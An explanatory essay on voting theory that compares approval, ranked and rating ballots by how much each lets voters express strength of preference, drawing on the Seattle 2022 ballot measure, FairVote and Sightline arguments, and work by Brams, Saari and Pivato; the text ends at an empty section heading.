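# Approval, Ranked and Rating Ballots: How Much Each Lets Voters Say About Strength of Preference

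## What approval, ranked and rating ballots let a voter say

In most elections the voter names one candidate. Approval, ranked and rating ballots let the voter say more. On an approval ballot the voter marks as many candidates as he or she is willing to support. On a ranked ballot the voter puts the candidates in order, and on a rating ballot the voter gives each one a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 5. Delemazure's doctoral thesis, *Expressive Ballots for Voting Systems and Political Analysis* (2025), lists Australia, Ireland and Malta among the countries that elect politicians with ranked ballots, and St. Louis, Missouri, and Fargo, North Dakota, among the places that have held approval elections. Ratings are more familiar outside politics, where people score films and restaurants.

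The three ballots differ in what they show about strength of preference, meaning how much more a voter wants one candidate than another. A voter who loves one candidate and can barely tolerate a second may mark both on an approval ballot, and the two marks look the same. Critics of approval voting consider this a serious defect. Its defenders reply that rankings have the same problem, since a ranking doesn't show whether the voter prefers the first candidate to the second by a lot or a little. Advocates of rating ballots accept both criticisms and propose that voters give each candidate a numerical score. Some theorists hold that an election should ignore strength of preference altogether.

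### The ballot and the count

"Voting systems combine balloting methods with decision rules," Merrill and Nagel (1987) wrote in *The Effect of Approval Balloting on Strategic Voting under Alternative Decision Rules*. People routinely argue about a ballot and a way of counting it as if the two always went together.

Under approval voting, the usual count for approval ballots, the candidate with the most marks wins. Under score voting (also called range voting), the usual count for rating ballots, the candidate with the highest total rating wins. Approval voting is therefore score voting with only two possible ratings, 0 and 1. Rating ballots can also be counted by other methods, such as STAR voting, which adds a runoff between the two highest scorers.

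Ranked ballots have no single obvious counting method. The usual one in the United States is instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans tend to call ranked-choice voting. Each ballot first counts for its top-ranked candidate. The candidate with the fewest ballots is eliminated, and each of those ballots moves to the next candidate ranked on it who is still in the race. This repeats until one candidate remains or, in practice, until one holds more than half of the ballots and can no longer be overtaken. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, explains in *What is the Difference Between Approval Voting and Ranked Choice Voting* that a ballot is no longer counted once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. The Borda count instead awards points by position. With four candidates, a ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third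 and none to its last.

The same ranked ballots can elect different candidates depending on how they are counted. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, construct an example with eight voters and four candidates. Three voters rank the candidates W, X, Y, Z, three rank them Z, W, Y, X, and two rank them X, Z, Y, W. Under IRV, Y is eliminated first because nobody ranks Y first. X is eliminated next, X's two ballots pass to Z, and Z beats W by five to three. Under the Borda count, W wins with 15 points to Z's 13. In the same example every voter approves their top three candidates, so Y, whom IRV eliminated first, wins under approval voting with approval from all eight. Such cases are not hard to find, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*. An objection to IRV may therefore not be an objection to ranked ballots, since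 a good objection to ranked ballots applies to every way of counting them.

### Utility, order and gaps

Judging what a ballot leaves out requires some account of the voter's preferences. Theorists use utility, a number for how good a voter thinks it would be if a given candidate won. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all of a voter's utilities, or adding five to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. Both changes preserve the order of the candidates and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Ordinal information is the order alone, while cardinal information also includes the relative gaps. If a voter's utilities for three candidates are 10, 9 and 0, the gap between the second and third candidates is nine times the gap between the first and second, whatever the scale.

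That comparison involves only one voter. Comparing one voter's gaps with another's also requires assuming that a point of utility means the same thing to both. Anyone who reads a sum of ratings as a sum of utilities relies on this assumption.

The vocabulary can be misleading. Delemazure credits rankings with expressing "the relative intensity of the preferences", but the context shows that he means which of two approved candidates the voter likes better, which is order rather than strength. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) criticizes plain rankings for treating adjacent positions as equally spaced. This is a fair description of the Borda count, where each place is worth one point more than the place below it, but it is not quite true of the ranking itself, which has no spacing until the count assigns points.

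### Three voters

Suppose three voters are choosing among candidates A, B and C. Each voter approves every candidate whose utility is above that voter's own average, which is a sensible cutoff for someone with no idea who is likely to win. The voters' averages are about 6.3, 3.7 and 6.3.

| | Utilities for A, B, C | Ranked ballot | Approval ballot | Rating ballot (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10, 9, 0 | A, B, C | A and B | 5, 4, 0 |
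| Voter 2 | 10, 1, 0 | A, B, C | A only | 5, 1, 0 |
| Voter 3 | 9, 10, 0 | B, A, C | A and B | 4, 5, 0 |

Voter 1 likes B nearly as much as A, while Voter 2 finds B almost as bad as C, yet they submit the same ranking. Their approval ballots differ because B falls above Voter 1's cutoff and below Voter 2's. Voters 1 and 3 disagree about who is the best candidate but submit the same approval ballot. Only the rating ballots are different for all three voters.

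Voters could copy their utilities directly onto a scale of 0 to 10, but on a scale of 0 to 5 a utility of 9 becomes 4.5, which is not on the ballot. The table assumes that voters round in a way that preserves their order of preference. If Voters 1 and 3 both rounded up, each would write 5, 5, 0, and their ballots would be identical, as they are under approval. A scale of 0 to 5 has only six ratings, so with seven or more candidates some must share a rating however voters round.

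Neither an approval ballot nor a ranking can be worked out from the other. Brams and Sanver call the two kinds of information "fundamentally different" and write them together with a bar between the approved candidates and the rest, so Voter 1 is AB|C, Voter 2 is A|BC and Voter 3 is BA|C. A ranking leaves out the bar, and an approval ballot leaves out the order of the letters on each side of it. The two are still related, because a sincere voter ranks every approved candidate above every disapproved one. Terzopoulou, Lang and Zwicker (2025), in *Approval compatible voting rules*, use this link to show that a ballot approving two of four candidates is compatible with four different rankings. A ranking of four candidates leaves three places where the bar could go, provided the voter approves at least one candidate but not all of them.

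An approval ballot identifies the voter's favourite only if the voter approves a single candidate, as Voter 2 does, whereas a ranked ballot always lists the favourite first. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), a study of how the order in which voters encounter the options affects their ballots, bases its main result on this difference.

An approval ballot lets a voter who likes A and B equally mark both, whereas a strict ranking forces the voter to invent an order. This advantage is limited because a voter with utilities 10, 10, 0 casts the same approval ballot as Voters 1 and 3. Two marks may mean that the voter has no preference between A and B, or that the voter has one but had no way to state it. Lackner and Skowron (2022), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, a book on electing committees, point out that a voter may also leave a candidate unmarked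 out of either opposition or neutrality, and the ballot doesn't show which.

A rating ballot can show order, ties and gaps together, but it does not by itself show which candidates the voter finds acceptable. Readers can work out the approval ballots in the table from the ratings if they apply the rule about averages. Without such a rule, a 4 might mean that the voter would gladly approve the candidate, or only that the voter considers the candidate the lesser of two evils.

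### How many ballots are possible

So far, this section has covered whether a voter can record an order of candidates, the gaps between them, or indifference. When people call one ballot more expressive than another, they sometimes mean something cruder, that voters have more ways to fill it in. They may also mean that more of what the voter wrote affects the result. A ballot can be more expressive in one of these three senses but not in another, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion in the debate.

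With m candidates, a yes or no for each gives 2^m possible approval ballots. Approving everyone and approving no one both leave the margins between candidates unchanged, so Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, class both as ways to abstain. That leaves 2^m − 2 ballots that can affect the result. A strict ranking allows m choices for first place, m − 1 for second, and so on, giving m! possible ballots. A scale of 0 to 5 allows six values for each candidate, giving 6^m.

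| | Formula | 3 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ballots | 2^m | 8 | 32 |
| Approval ballots that can affect the result | 2^m − 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Strict rankings | m! | 6 | 120 |
| Ratings from 0 to 5 | 6^m | 216 | 7,776 |

Delemazure describes 2^m, the number of possible approval ballots with m candidates, as significantly smaller than m!, the number of possible rankings, and cites this as a sign that approval ballots are less expressive. But 2^m is smaller only when there are at least four candidates (16 against 24 with four). With three candidates, there are eight approval ballots and six rankings, or six of each without the two approval ballots that amount to abstaining (approving everyone or no one).

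That tie is a good reason to distrust these counts, because the six useful approval ballots and the six rankings express different things, as Voters 1, 2 and 3 showed. Three of the approval ballots support one candidate and three support two. As Robert Weber notes in *Approval Voting*, approving two candidates out of three has the same effect on the candidates' relative totals as a negative vote against the third. The six approval ballots therefore amount to three votes for a candidate and three votes against one, while each ranking puts all three candidates in order.

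The figures for rating ballots are also inflated. A voter who gives every candidate the same rating has abstained, whatever the rating. And since score voting depends only on the differences between totals, ratings of 3, 2, 0 have the same effect as 4, 3, 1. Removing the abstentions and these duplicates leaves 90 of the 216 ballots for three candidates and 4,650 of the 7,776 for five. Some of the remaining differences do matter. Heitzig and Simmons observe that a voter can support a single candidate in many ways on a rating ballot, with different effects. For example, ratings of 5, 0, 0 add five times as much to that candidate's total as 1, 0, 0.

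For rankings, m! is instead an undercount, because it includes only complete orders and many real elections let voters stop early. Including every partial list and the blank ballot raises the total to 16 for three candidates and 326 for five, though some of these are again duplicates, since ranking four candidates out of five also settles who is last.

Comparing the number of possible answers also exaggerates the difference between formats, since each additional yes-or-no question doubles that number. Measured in such questions, or bits, five candidates require 5 bits for an approval ballot, about 6.9 for a ranking and about 12.9 for a set of ratings. The ratings therefore hold between two and three times as much information as the approval ballot, although they allow 243 times as many answers. Each bit counts the same whether it records a gap the voter feels strongly about or a choice between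 two candidates the voter has never heard of.

### How much of the ballot the count uses

Voters may record preferences that don't affect the result. If Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank the candidates and officials count the ballots by IRV, A wins in the first round with two of the three first choices, so officials don't need to look at the second and third choices. Score voting counts every number. Voter 1's ballot puts A ahead of B by one point, Voter 2's puts A ahead by four, and Voter 3's puts B ahead by one. Approval voting also counts every mark, but only Voter 2's ballot affects the margin between A and B.

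*The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (De Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) shows how IRV can treat different rankings alike. Suppose there are five candidates, P, Q, R, S and T, and the count eliminates T first, then S, R and Q, leaving P as the winner. One voter ranks them R, T, S, P, Q and another ranks them R, P, Q, S, T. The first voter puts T second and the other puts T last, but both ballots count for R until R is eliminated. Since S and T are already gone by then, both ballots pass to P, and replacing one with the other would not change the count in any round.

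Under IRV, two rankings have the same effect for a given order of elimination if they send the ballot to the same candidates in turn. The six rankings of three candidates fall into four groups with the same effect, and the 120 rankings of five candidates fall into 16, fewer than the 30 approval ballots that can affect a five-candidate approval election. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IRV, because voters do not know the order of elimination in advance and a different order would group the rankings differently. Still, it shows that 120 is a poor measure of how much a ranking can express under IRV. Under the Borda count, where each position earns a different number of points, all 120 rankings have different effects.

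Computer scientists have a more general measure, communication complexity, which is the number of bits voters must send in the worst case under the most efficient method of questioning them. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, found that IRV, which they call the single transferable vote, needs fewer bits than approval voting, and that the Borda count needs more than either. IRV needs so few because an official can question voters in stages. The official first asks each voter for a favourite. When a candidate drops out, the official asks only that candidate's supporters whom they prefer among those who remain, so most voters never have to give a full ranking. De Panafieu and colleagues proved that no method of questioning can improve on this one by more than a constant factor. With m candidates, the bits needed per voter grow with the square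 of the logarithm of m, which for large fields is far less than the m log m needed for the Borda count.

These statements describe how the burden grows as the number of candidates gets large, so they do not settle which count uses more information in a race with four or five candidates. The telephone example also does not apply to a polling station, because a voter filling in a paper ballot has to write out the whole ranking in advance, without knowing which parts of it will be needed.

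## Why critics say approval ballots are too coarse

In November 2022, Seattle voters had to choose between approval and ranked ballots, and critics made much of their case against approval voting during the campaign. The group Seattle Approves had collected enough signatures to force a public vote on approval ballots for the city's primaries, which send two candidates for each office to a general election. The city council responded by adding a ranked-choice alternative.

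Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1A and 1B* gives the wording and certified results of Seattle's vote. The first question asked whether to adopt either approval or ranked ballots, and the second asked which one. Voters who opposed any change could still answer the second question. The change passed with 50.95% of the vote, a margin of just under 6,000 votes, and voters preferred ranked ballots to approval ballots by 75.77% to 24.23%. At least 124,000 of the answers to the second question came from people who had not voted yes on the first, so the preference for ranked ballots included the views of many people who had not backed a change. According to GeekWire's *Latest vote count shows Seattle approving plan to change voting in primaries*, the new system would not take effect until 2027.

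The result doesn't show how many voters thought approval ballots were too coarse, because the ranked-choice side also argued that approval voting was untried and legally risky. Alan Durning of the Sightline Institute, a Seattle think tank that endorsed the ranked option, made all three arguments in an article before the vote. He put coarseness first, writing that approval voting is "too basic to represent a voter's preferences".

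Critics who call approval ballots too coarse usually claim that the ballot hides a preference the voter has, that marking a second choice can make the first choice lose, and that voters find this way of voting frustrating. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

### The preference that goes unrecorded

Durning imagines a voter who would be elated with Joe Biden, could get excited about Amy Klobuchar, would be satisfied with Cory Booker and could tolerate Pete Buttigieg. On an approval ballot, this voter can only mark each candidate or leave them blank. Durning complains that this is "as if no one had ever invented numbers". FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, also argues in *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting* that voters cannot "express stronger and weaker preferences" on an approval ballot, whereas a ranked ballot lets them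 state a preference between any two candidates.

This describes the approval ballot correctly. But it is a slightly odd argument for rankings, because elated, excited, satisfied and tolerant are degrees of liking, and a ranking would keep only their order.

Ballots that hide a preference can do real damage. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) recounts how this happened in the presidential election of 1800. Under the original Constitution, each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes, and the runner-up became vice president. Thomas Jefferson's electors all voted for both Jefferson and his running mate, Aaron Burr, so the two tied. The electors meant Jefferson to be president, but they could not record that on their ballots. The House of Representatives needed seven days and 36 ballots to break the tie, and the Twelfth Amendment soon gave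 electors a single vote for president. The old rule was not approval voting, because electors had exactly two votes and were filling two offices, but it shared the feature that critics object to, that two marks on one ballot look the same.

FairVote also calls approval ballots "more subjective" than rankings. One voter may approve only candidates they actively like, while another approves everyone they find acceptable, so two people with identical opinions can submit different ballots. A candidate whom most voters like best can also lose to one who is nobody's favourite. Suppose six of ten voters prefer A to B to C and approve A and B, while the other four prefer C to B to A and approve C and B. B wins with ten approvals to A's six. The ballots don't show that a majority put A first. They also don't show how much those six voters prefer A to B, and whether B's victory is a bad result depends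 on that.

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, presses the point further. Cohen, in *Approval Voting Is A Bad Idea*, argues that approval voting keeps one of its main promises only if voters' opinions are as binary as their ballots. The promise is that approval voting has no spoilers, meaning that a losing candidate's presence never changes who wins. Cohen's example uses three parties of nearly equal size. Nine voters with the same three orders of preference are enough to follow the argument:

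- 4 voters prefer A to B to C.
- 3 voters prefer B to C to A.
- 2 voters prefer C to A to B.

Suppose the first group approves A and B, and everyone else approves only a favourite. B wins with seven votes, ahead of A with four and C with two. If C drops out and all nine voters keep their old marks, B still beats A by seven to four. But the four voters in the first group now approve both remaining candidates and C's two supporters approve neither, so their ballots don't distinguish between A and B, even though all six voters prefer A. If these six vote only for A instead, A wins by six to three, so C's presence did change the winner. Avoiding this conclusion requires assuming that voters who approve both candidates, or neither, have no preference between them.

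In a comment below the post, a reader objects that nobody in the research literature believes preferences are yes-or-no, and that simulations of approval voting give voters utilities on a continuous scale. The reader is right about the simulations but too sweeping about the literature. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, noted that Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, two of approval voting's leading advocates, had relied in part on a "critical and controversial assumption" that voters sort candidates into just two levels. Cohen's objection refutes the unqualified promise about spoilers. It doesn't show that approval voting chooses worse winners than ranked methods do, since Cohen uses the same three parties to show that ranked ballots can't prevent spoilers either.

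### How a second approval can defeat the first choice

If each of the nine voters approves only a favourite, A wins with four approvals, while B gets three and a third candidate gets two. If A's four supporters also approve B, their second choice, B wins with seven and their favourite loses.

A voting method satisfies later-no-harm if supporting an additional, less preferred candidate can never cause a more preferred one to lose. Approval voting fails it. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) passes, because a ballot counts for its second choice only after its first choice has been eliminated. Under IRV, A's supporters could safely rank B second. C would be eliminated, and A would beat B six to three.

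Withholding a second approval can hurt a voter just as much. If B's three supporters mark only B, and everyone else also marks only a favourite, the winner is A, the candidate B's supporters like least. If they also marked C, C would win with five votes, and they would get their second choice instead of their last. Durning describes this as a dilemma between "helping their favorite and guarding against their least favorite". The better choice depends on how other people vote, which a voter can only guess.

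The political scientist Lee Drutman draws a stronger conclusion in *Why RCV beats approval voting*. He argues that voters with genuine preferences want to do everything they can for their favourite, "which means only voting for that person". B's supporters are a counterexample, because they have genuine preferences but get the worst possible result if they vote only for B.

FairVote's 2011 paper treats the failure of later-no-harm as a "practical flaw", distinct from the theoretical flaws that every voting method has. In its example, seven of ten voters like Jill best and three like Jack best. Five of Jill's supporters can tolerate Jack, so they follow the instructions and approve both. Jack's supporters can tolerate Jill too, but they approve only Jack because they realize she is his only serious rival. Jack wins by eight approvals to seven, although Jill is the first choice of 70% of voters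 and acceptable to all of them.

The example depends on one side understanding the race better than the other. If Jill's supporters had also known that only Jack could beat her, they would have had no reason to approve him, and she would have won by seven to three. FairVote predicts that they would learn this by the next election, and that approval voting would then look much like ordinary voting for one candidate. An example with ten voters can't establish that people would behave this way.

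Real cases of the harm are hard to document because an approval ballot doesn't record which of the approved candidates a voter prefers. In 2016 the Independent Party of Oregon held an online presidential poll with approval ballots. Bernie Sanders received 488 votes and Donald Trump 469, and 24 people voted for both. FairVote's *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice* says that if 19 of the 24 preferred Trump, they helped to defeat their own favourite. (It would have taken 20, since losing 19 votes would have left Sanders tied with Trump.) But nobody can tell from the ballots how many of them did prefer Trump.

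### Does a second approval halve the first?

Durning also argues that a second approval dilutes the first. He writes that a voter who marks Elizabeth Warren and then Sanders has "just halved the weight of your Warren vote", and that adding Buttigieg cuts it to a third. Shannon Roers Jones, a candidate for mayor of Fargo in 2022, warned that each extra vote "dilutes the impact of your vote".

A voter who approves several candidates gives each of them a full vote. Suppose the candidates are Warren, Sanders, Buttigieg and Biden. A voter who approves only Warren gives her a one-vote gain against each of the other three. If the voter also approves Sanders, both Warren and Sanders gain one vote on Buttigieg and Biden, but the ballot no longer affects the contest between Warren and Sanders. The ballot now affects four of the six possible pairings instead of three. In general, a ballot that approves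 k of m candidates affects k(m − k) pairings.

A voter who approves Sanders as well as Warren gives Warren no help against Sanders but still helps her fully against everyone else. The second approval takes away much more than half of the ballot's value to Warren if Sanders is her main rival, but doesn't hurt her if he has no chance. Supporting a second candidate does halve the first one's support under cumulative voting, which Illinois once used for its legislature. Saari and Van Newenhizen explain that each Illinois voter had three votes and could give all three to one candidate or one and a half to each of two.

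Later in the same article, Durning asks whether someone who approves five candidates has "five times as much say" as someone who approves one. This contradicts the worry that extra approvals dilute a ballot. In a field of six, a ballot with one approval and a ballot with five each affect five pairings.

### A finer ballot is not always a cure

Critics tend to combine the complaints, but whether a more detailed ballot would remove the dilemma depends on how officials count it. FairVote's 2011 paper rejects score voting and the Borda count for the same reason it rejects approval voting. Under score voting, a few points for a voter's second choice can still be enough for that candidate to beat the voter's first choice. The voter can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by giving the second choice a low rating, which an approval ballot doesn't allow.

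FairVote's best historical example involves ranked ballots rather than approval ballots. More than a dozen American cities and several states adopted Bucklin voting in the early twentieth century. Voters ranked the candidates, and officials first counted only first choices. If nobody had a majority, they added all the second choices to the totals, then the third choices if needed, without eliminating anyone. Marking a second choice could therefore help that candidate beat the voter's first choice. In 16 statewide primaries in Alabama between 1916 and 1930, an average of 87% of voters named only one candidate. FairVote contrasts this with Oakland's 2010 mayoral race, which used IRV and in which more than 85% of voters ranked at least two. The two places, eighty years apart, differ in many ways besides the counting rule, but being able to rank more candidates did not lead most Alabama voters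 to do so.

At the other extreme, ordinary voting for one candidate satisfies later-no-harm because the voter cannot support a second choice. The property concerns only whether voters can safely add information, not how much they can add or how much of it affects the result.

### Whether voters find it frustrating

Durning says approval voting can be "frustrating for voters" and that the more they care, "the more painful the choice". Drutman predicts "a lot more cognitive strain". Both infer these reactions from the dilemma voters face, and neither cites a survey that asked them. The inference is reasonable for voters with a clear favourite, a tolerable second choice and a dreaded third, but weaker for those who like several candidates about equally or see only one worth supporting.

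Durning estimates that most voters in Fargo and St. Louis approved only one candidate, but they may have done so out of frustration, for tactical reasons, or because they found no other candidate acceptable.

FairVote cites a 2009 vote in which Dartmouth College alumni abolished approval voting for trustee elections by 81% to 19%. The vote clearly shows dissatisfaction, though not obviously with filling in the ballot. Dissident candidates nominated by petition had won a series of upsets against the alumni association's nominees, and the student newspaper complained that the official candidates were splitting the majority's vote. Alumni who disliked those winners had a reason to want a new rule even if they had found the old ballot easy.

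In the Oregon poll, voters used approval ballots for both presidential candidates and five proposals on government transparency. On average, they approved 1.38 candidates and nearly four proposals. FairVote attributes the difference to competition, because the proposals didn't have to defeat one another. But each proposal had at least 66% support, so part of the difference may be that voters liked more of the proposals. Still, the result fits the view that voters have trouble with yes-or-no marks mainly when the options compete.

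### One set of rankings, three possible winners

Saari and Van Newenhizen think voters have too many ways to fill in an approval ballot, whereas Durning thinks they have too few. Voters who rank the candidates in the same order can approve different numbers of them, and those choices can decide the election.

The same nine voters can elect any of the three candidates. A wins when everyone approves one candidate, B wins when only the first group approves two, and C wins when only the second group does. No voter's order of preference changes between these cases, and no one approves a candidate without also approving every candidate they like better.

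Saari and Van Newenhizen proved that, for some electorates, the same rankings can produce every possible finishing order under any method that lets voters choose among different ways of tallying a ranking. They call such a method "completely indeterminate". Approval voting is one example, because with three candidates a voter can give one point to their first choice alone or one point to each of their top two. The proof starts with equal numbers of voters holding each possible ranking, so that the candidates tie if everyone chooses the same tally. Small changes in which tally voters choose can then move the totals away from the tie in any direction.

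The same rankings can produce different approval winners even when there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats each of the others head to head. The nine voters have no such candidate, since A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. A defender might therefore call them a special case in which perhaps no candidate has a good claim to win. But in Saari and Van Newenhizen's own example, six voters prefer A to C to B, five prefer B to C to A, and four prefer C to B to A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by nine to six and B by ten to five. Yet A wins if everyone approves one candidate, B wins if two of C's supporters also approve B, and C wins if three of the other voters also approve C.

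The example also counts against single-choice voting, which always elects A here even though nine of the fifteen voters like A least. That predictability is little advantage when the result is bad, and approval voting at least gives C a chance. Saari and Van Newenhizen accept that single-choice voting needs replacing, and they point out that the Borda count elects C. But their theorem also covers the Borda count when voters may leave candidates unranked. It covers score voting too, so it doesn't support critics who object to approval ballots because they want a rating scale.

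Critics recognize that defenders value the freedom to choose an approval cutoff because it lets voters express intensity, but they ask whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that "far from being a vice, indeterminacy is a virtue". The result varies because voters' cutoffs carry information about their utilities that rankings leave out.

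An example with invented utilities illustrates the critics' point. Each of the nine voters has a utility of 10 for their first choice and 0 for their last. A second choice is worth 9 to a voter who likes it nearly as much as the first, and 1 to a voter who hardly likes it. As in the earlier example of three voters, voters approve every candidate whose utility is above their own average for all the candidates.

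| Who likes the second choice nearly as much as the first | Approvals for A, B, C | Winner | Total utility of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 3, 2 | A | 42, 34, 23 |
| Only the first group | 4, 7, 2 | B | 42, 66, 23 |
| Only the second group | 4, 3, 5 | C | 42, 34, 47 |

In each row, approval voting elects the candidate with the highest total utility. The rankings are the same in all three rows, so IRV elects A every time. People who accept adding up different voters' utilities will think the approval winner changes because the electorates really differ.

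In *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, Brams and Sanver (2005) developed the reply, calling the line each voter draws between acceptable and unacceptable candidates "critical information". They also showed that candidate A cannot win if the voters who rank some rival B first and A last outnumber those who prefer A to B. The first group always approves B and never A, and the second group is too small to make up the difference. Within this limit, though, they agreed that approval voting can elect even a candidate who would lose to every rival in a two-way vote.

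In their rejoinder, Saari and Van Newenhizen objected that Brams and colleagues had praised responsiveness without weighing it against its drawbacks. They argued that most sets of rankings allow more than one result, that small changes in voters' decisions can change the winner, and that a small "maverick" group could therefore decide an election. The nine-voter example supports the point about small changes, since A wins by 4 to 3 to 2, but B wins if just two of A's supporters also mark B. But counting the sets of rankings that allow several winners does not estimate how often voters' cutoffs would actually change the winner.

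In 2006, Saari, in *Which is better*, welcomed Brams and Sanver's "belated agreement" that so many results were possible, and repeated that under approval voting people "can elect what they do not want". The first row of the table shows how. A's supporters hardly like B. Suppose a misleading poll convinces them that A is out of the running and the race is between B and C. They sensibly mark B as well as A, and B wins with seven votes, although A has the higher total utility and would have won without the poll. They would have cast the same ballots in the second row, where they liked B nearly as much as A. Brams and colleagues are right that a cutoff can reflect strength of preference, but it can just as easily reflect a mistaken guess about who is ahead, and the people counting the ballots cannot tell which.

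## Why approval's defenders say rankings hide strength of preference too

Sustained academic work on approval voting dates from the late 1970s, and its best-known early statement is Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn's 1978 article *Approval Voting*. They argued mainly against the ordinary ballot that allows one choice, writing that approval voting lets voters "tune their preferences more finely". They also dismissed ranking schemes such as the Borda count as "both too complicated and unnecessary" for electing a single winner. Later defenders added the argument that rankings hide strength of preference, in response to critics who held up ranked ballots as more expressive.

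The 1978 article's central theorem concerns voters who sort the candidates into two levels and have no preference within either level. Such a voter has only one sensible approval ballot, which marks everyone in the upper level. If all voters are like this, approval voting always elects a Condorcet winner or a candidate tied for that position, and no other single-round method without rankings guarantees this. But an approval ballot records everything these voters think, so the theorem is no defense against the complaint that approval ballots leave out part of what other voters think. With four or more levels, a voter may do best to skip one candidate while marking another they like less. Someone who prefers a to b to c to d, and expects a to tie with b or c to tie with d, can break either tie the right way by marking a and c but not b.

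Two later defenders, Aaron Hamlin and Clay Shentrup, compare approval voting directly with IRV. Hamlin is a former executive director of the Center for Election Science, and Shentrup is an activist who wrote *Actually, approval voting beats RCV* in reply to Drutman's article. Between them, approval's defenders claim that rankings also omit how much voters prefer one candidate to another, that approval totals recover much of this information when many people vote, and that IRV ignores a large part of what voters write down.

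### Identical rankings, different electorates

Suppose 51 voters prefer A to B to C, and 49 prefer C to B to A. Every voter ranks B second, but the rankings don't show whether B is a good compromise or nearly as bad as the last choice. The table shows both possibilities, assuming each voter approves every candidate whose utility is above that voter's average.

| | Utilities of the 51 for A, B, C | Utilities of the 49 for A, B, C | Approvals for A, B, C | Total utility of A, B, C |
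|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a good compromise | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 10 | 51, 100, 49 | 510, 900, 490 |
| B is a poor compromise | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 10 | 51, 0, 49 | 510, 100, 490 |

Approval voting elects B in the first case and A in the second, each time the candidate with the highest total utility. No ranked count can do this, because the ranked ballots are the same in both cases. IRV elects A in the first round. A is also the Condorcet winner and wins the Borda count with 102 points to B's 100 and C's 98. A ranked count that elected B in the first case would also elect B in the second, where B is by far the worst choice.

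Theorists who work on ranked ballots accept that rankings hide strength of preference. In *Voting with Preference Intensities*, Kahng and colleagues showed that counting methods that ignore intensity can lose a significant amount of welfare. They propose keeping the ranking and letting voters mark where the gap between one option and the next is especially large.

An approval ballot shows only which side of the cutoff B is on. In this example, that is nearly enough to elect the candidate with the highest total utility if all 100 voters give B the same utility. They all mark B when that utility is above 5, and B has the highest total when it is above 5.1. The ballot does worse when the two groups disagree about B. Suppose A's supporters put B at 4 and C's supporters put B at 9. B's total utility is 645 and A's is 510, but A's supporters don't mark B, so A wins by 51 approvals to 49.

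The result also depends on voters not knowing who is likely to win. Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, explains that approving every candidate above one's average is the best strategy when there are many other voters and every candidate is equally likely to win. If A's supporters learned from a poll that B was the only serious rival, they would have good reason to stop approving B. A would then win the first case by 51 to 49, as under a ranked count.

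Approval's defenders are right that rankings hide how much more a voter likes one candidate than another, and that approval ballots sometimes reveal it. This is a good response to people who prefer rankings because they think rankings are more expressive, but it doesn't rebut the case for a rating scale, whose supporters can accept both points.

### How yes-or-no marks can add up to a measure of strength

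Defenders also argue that the crudeness of each approval ballot matters less than it seems, because rounding errors cancel out. One voter rounds a lukewarm opinion up to an approval and another rounds the same opinion down, so the total ends up about right.

The argument works exactly if voters' cutoffs are spread evenly over the utility scale and have nothing to do with which candidates they like. Put each voter's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A voter whose utility for a candidate is 0.7 approves that candidate if the cutoff falls below 0.7, which happens with probability 0.7. The expected share of voters who approve the candidate is therefore the average of all their utilities:

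expected approval share = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

The actual share will differ a little by chance. One voter's contribution has a variance of u(1 − u), which is at most 1/4, so the standard error of the share is at most 1/(2√n). With 10,000 voters, that limit is half a percentage point.

Approval totals also reflect the gap between voters' ratings of two candidates. A ballot separates the two only if the voter's cutoff falls between them, and the chance of that equals the gap. About one in ten voters who put A at 0.9 and B at 0.8 will mark A but not B, compared with about eight in ten of those who put them at 0.9 and 0.1. The margin between the two totals therefore shows how strongly voters prefer A on average, though no single ballot shows this for its voter. With 10,000 voters, the margin's standard error is also at most half a percentage point.

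Pivato (2013) proved a more general version in *Statistical utilitarianism*. In his model, voters honestly approve the candidates they consider good enough, and their cutoffs need not be spread evenly. Their utilities for approved candidates are drawn independently at random from one distribution, and their utilities for the rest from a lower one. Some voters may care more about the election than others, as long as these differences are also random. With a large enough electorate, the approval winner's average utility is almost certain to be within any chosen margin, however small, of the highest available.

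This relies on the strong assumption that the same distribution applies to every approved candidate. In a large electorate, that assumption rules out having one candidate whose approvers adore her and another whose approvers can barely stand him, which is the case critics of approval ballots have in mind.

Averaging can help rankings as well. Pivato proved a similar result for the Borda count with three candidates, assuming that second choices fall, on average, halfway between first and last choices. If that assumption is wrong and most voters like their second choice nearly as much as their first, as in the first row of the table, more of them will approve that second choice, but the Borda count will still give it one point out of two.

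Even this advantage depends on how voters choose their cutoffs. MacIver (2016), in *The Borda Count as a Randomized Limit of Approval Voting*, considers voters who pick a random number of candidates to approve, from one up to all but one, and then approve that many from the top of their ranking. He calls the model highly unrealistic, but it shows how the advantage could be lost. With three candidates, each voter would approve their first choice and toss a coin to decide whether to approve their second, however good or bad that candidate is. In an electorate of 100,000 divided 51 to 49 as before, B would get about 50,000 approvals in both cases and A would get 51,000. Approval voting would then reproduce the Borda count, and the totals would no longer reflect the gaps.

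### When cutoffs move together

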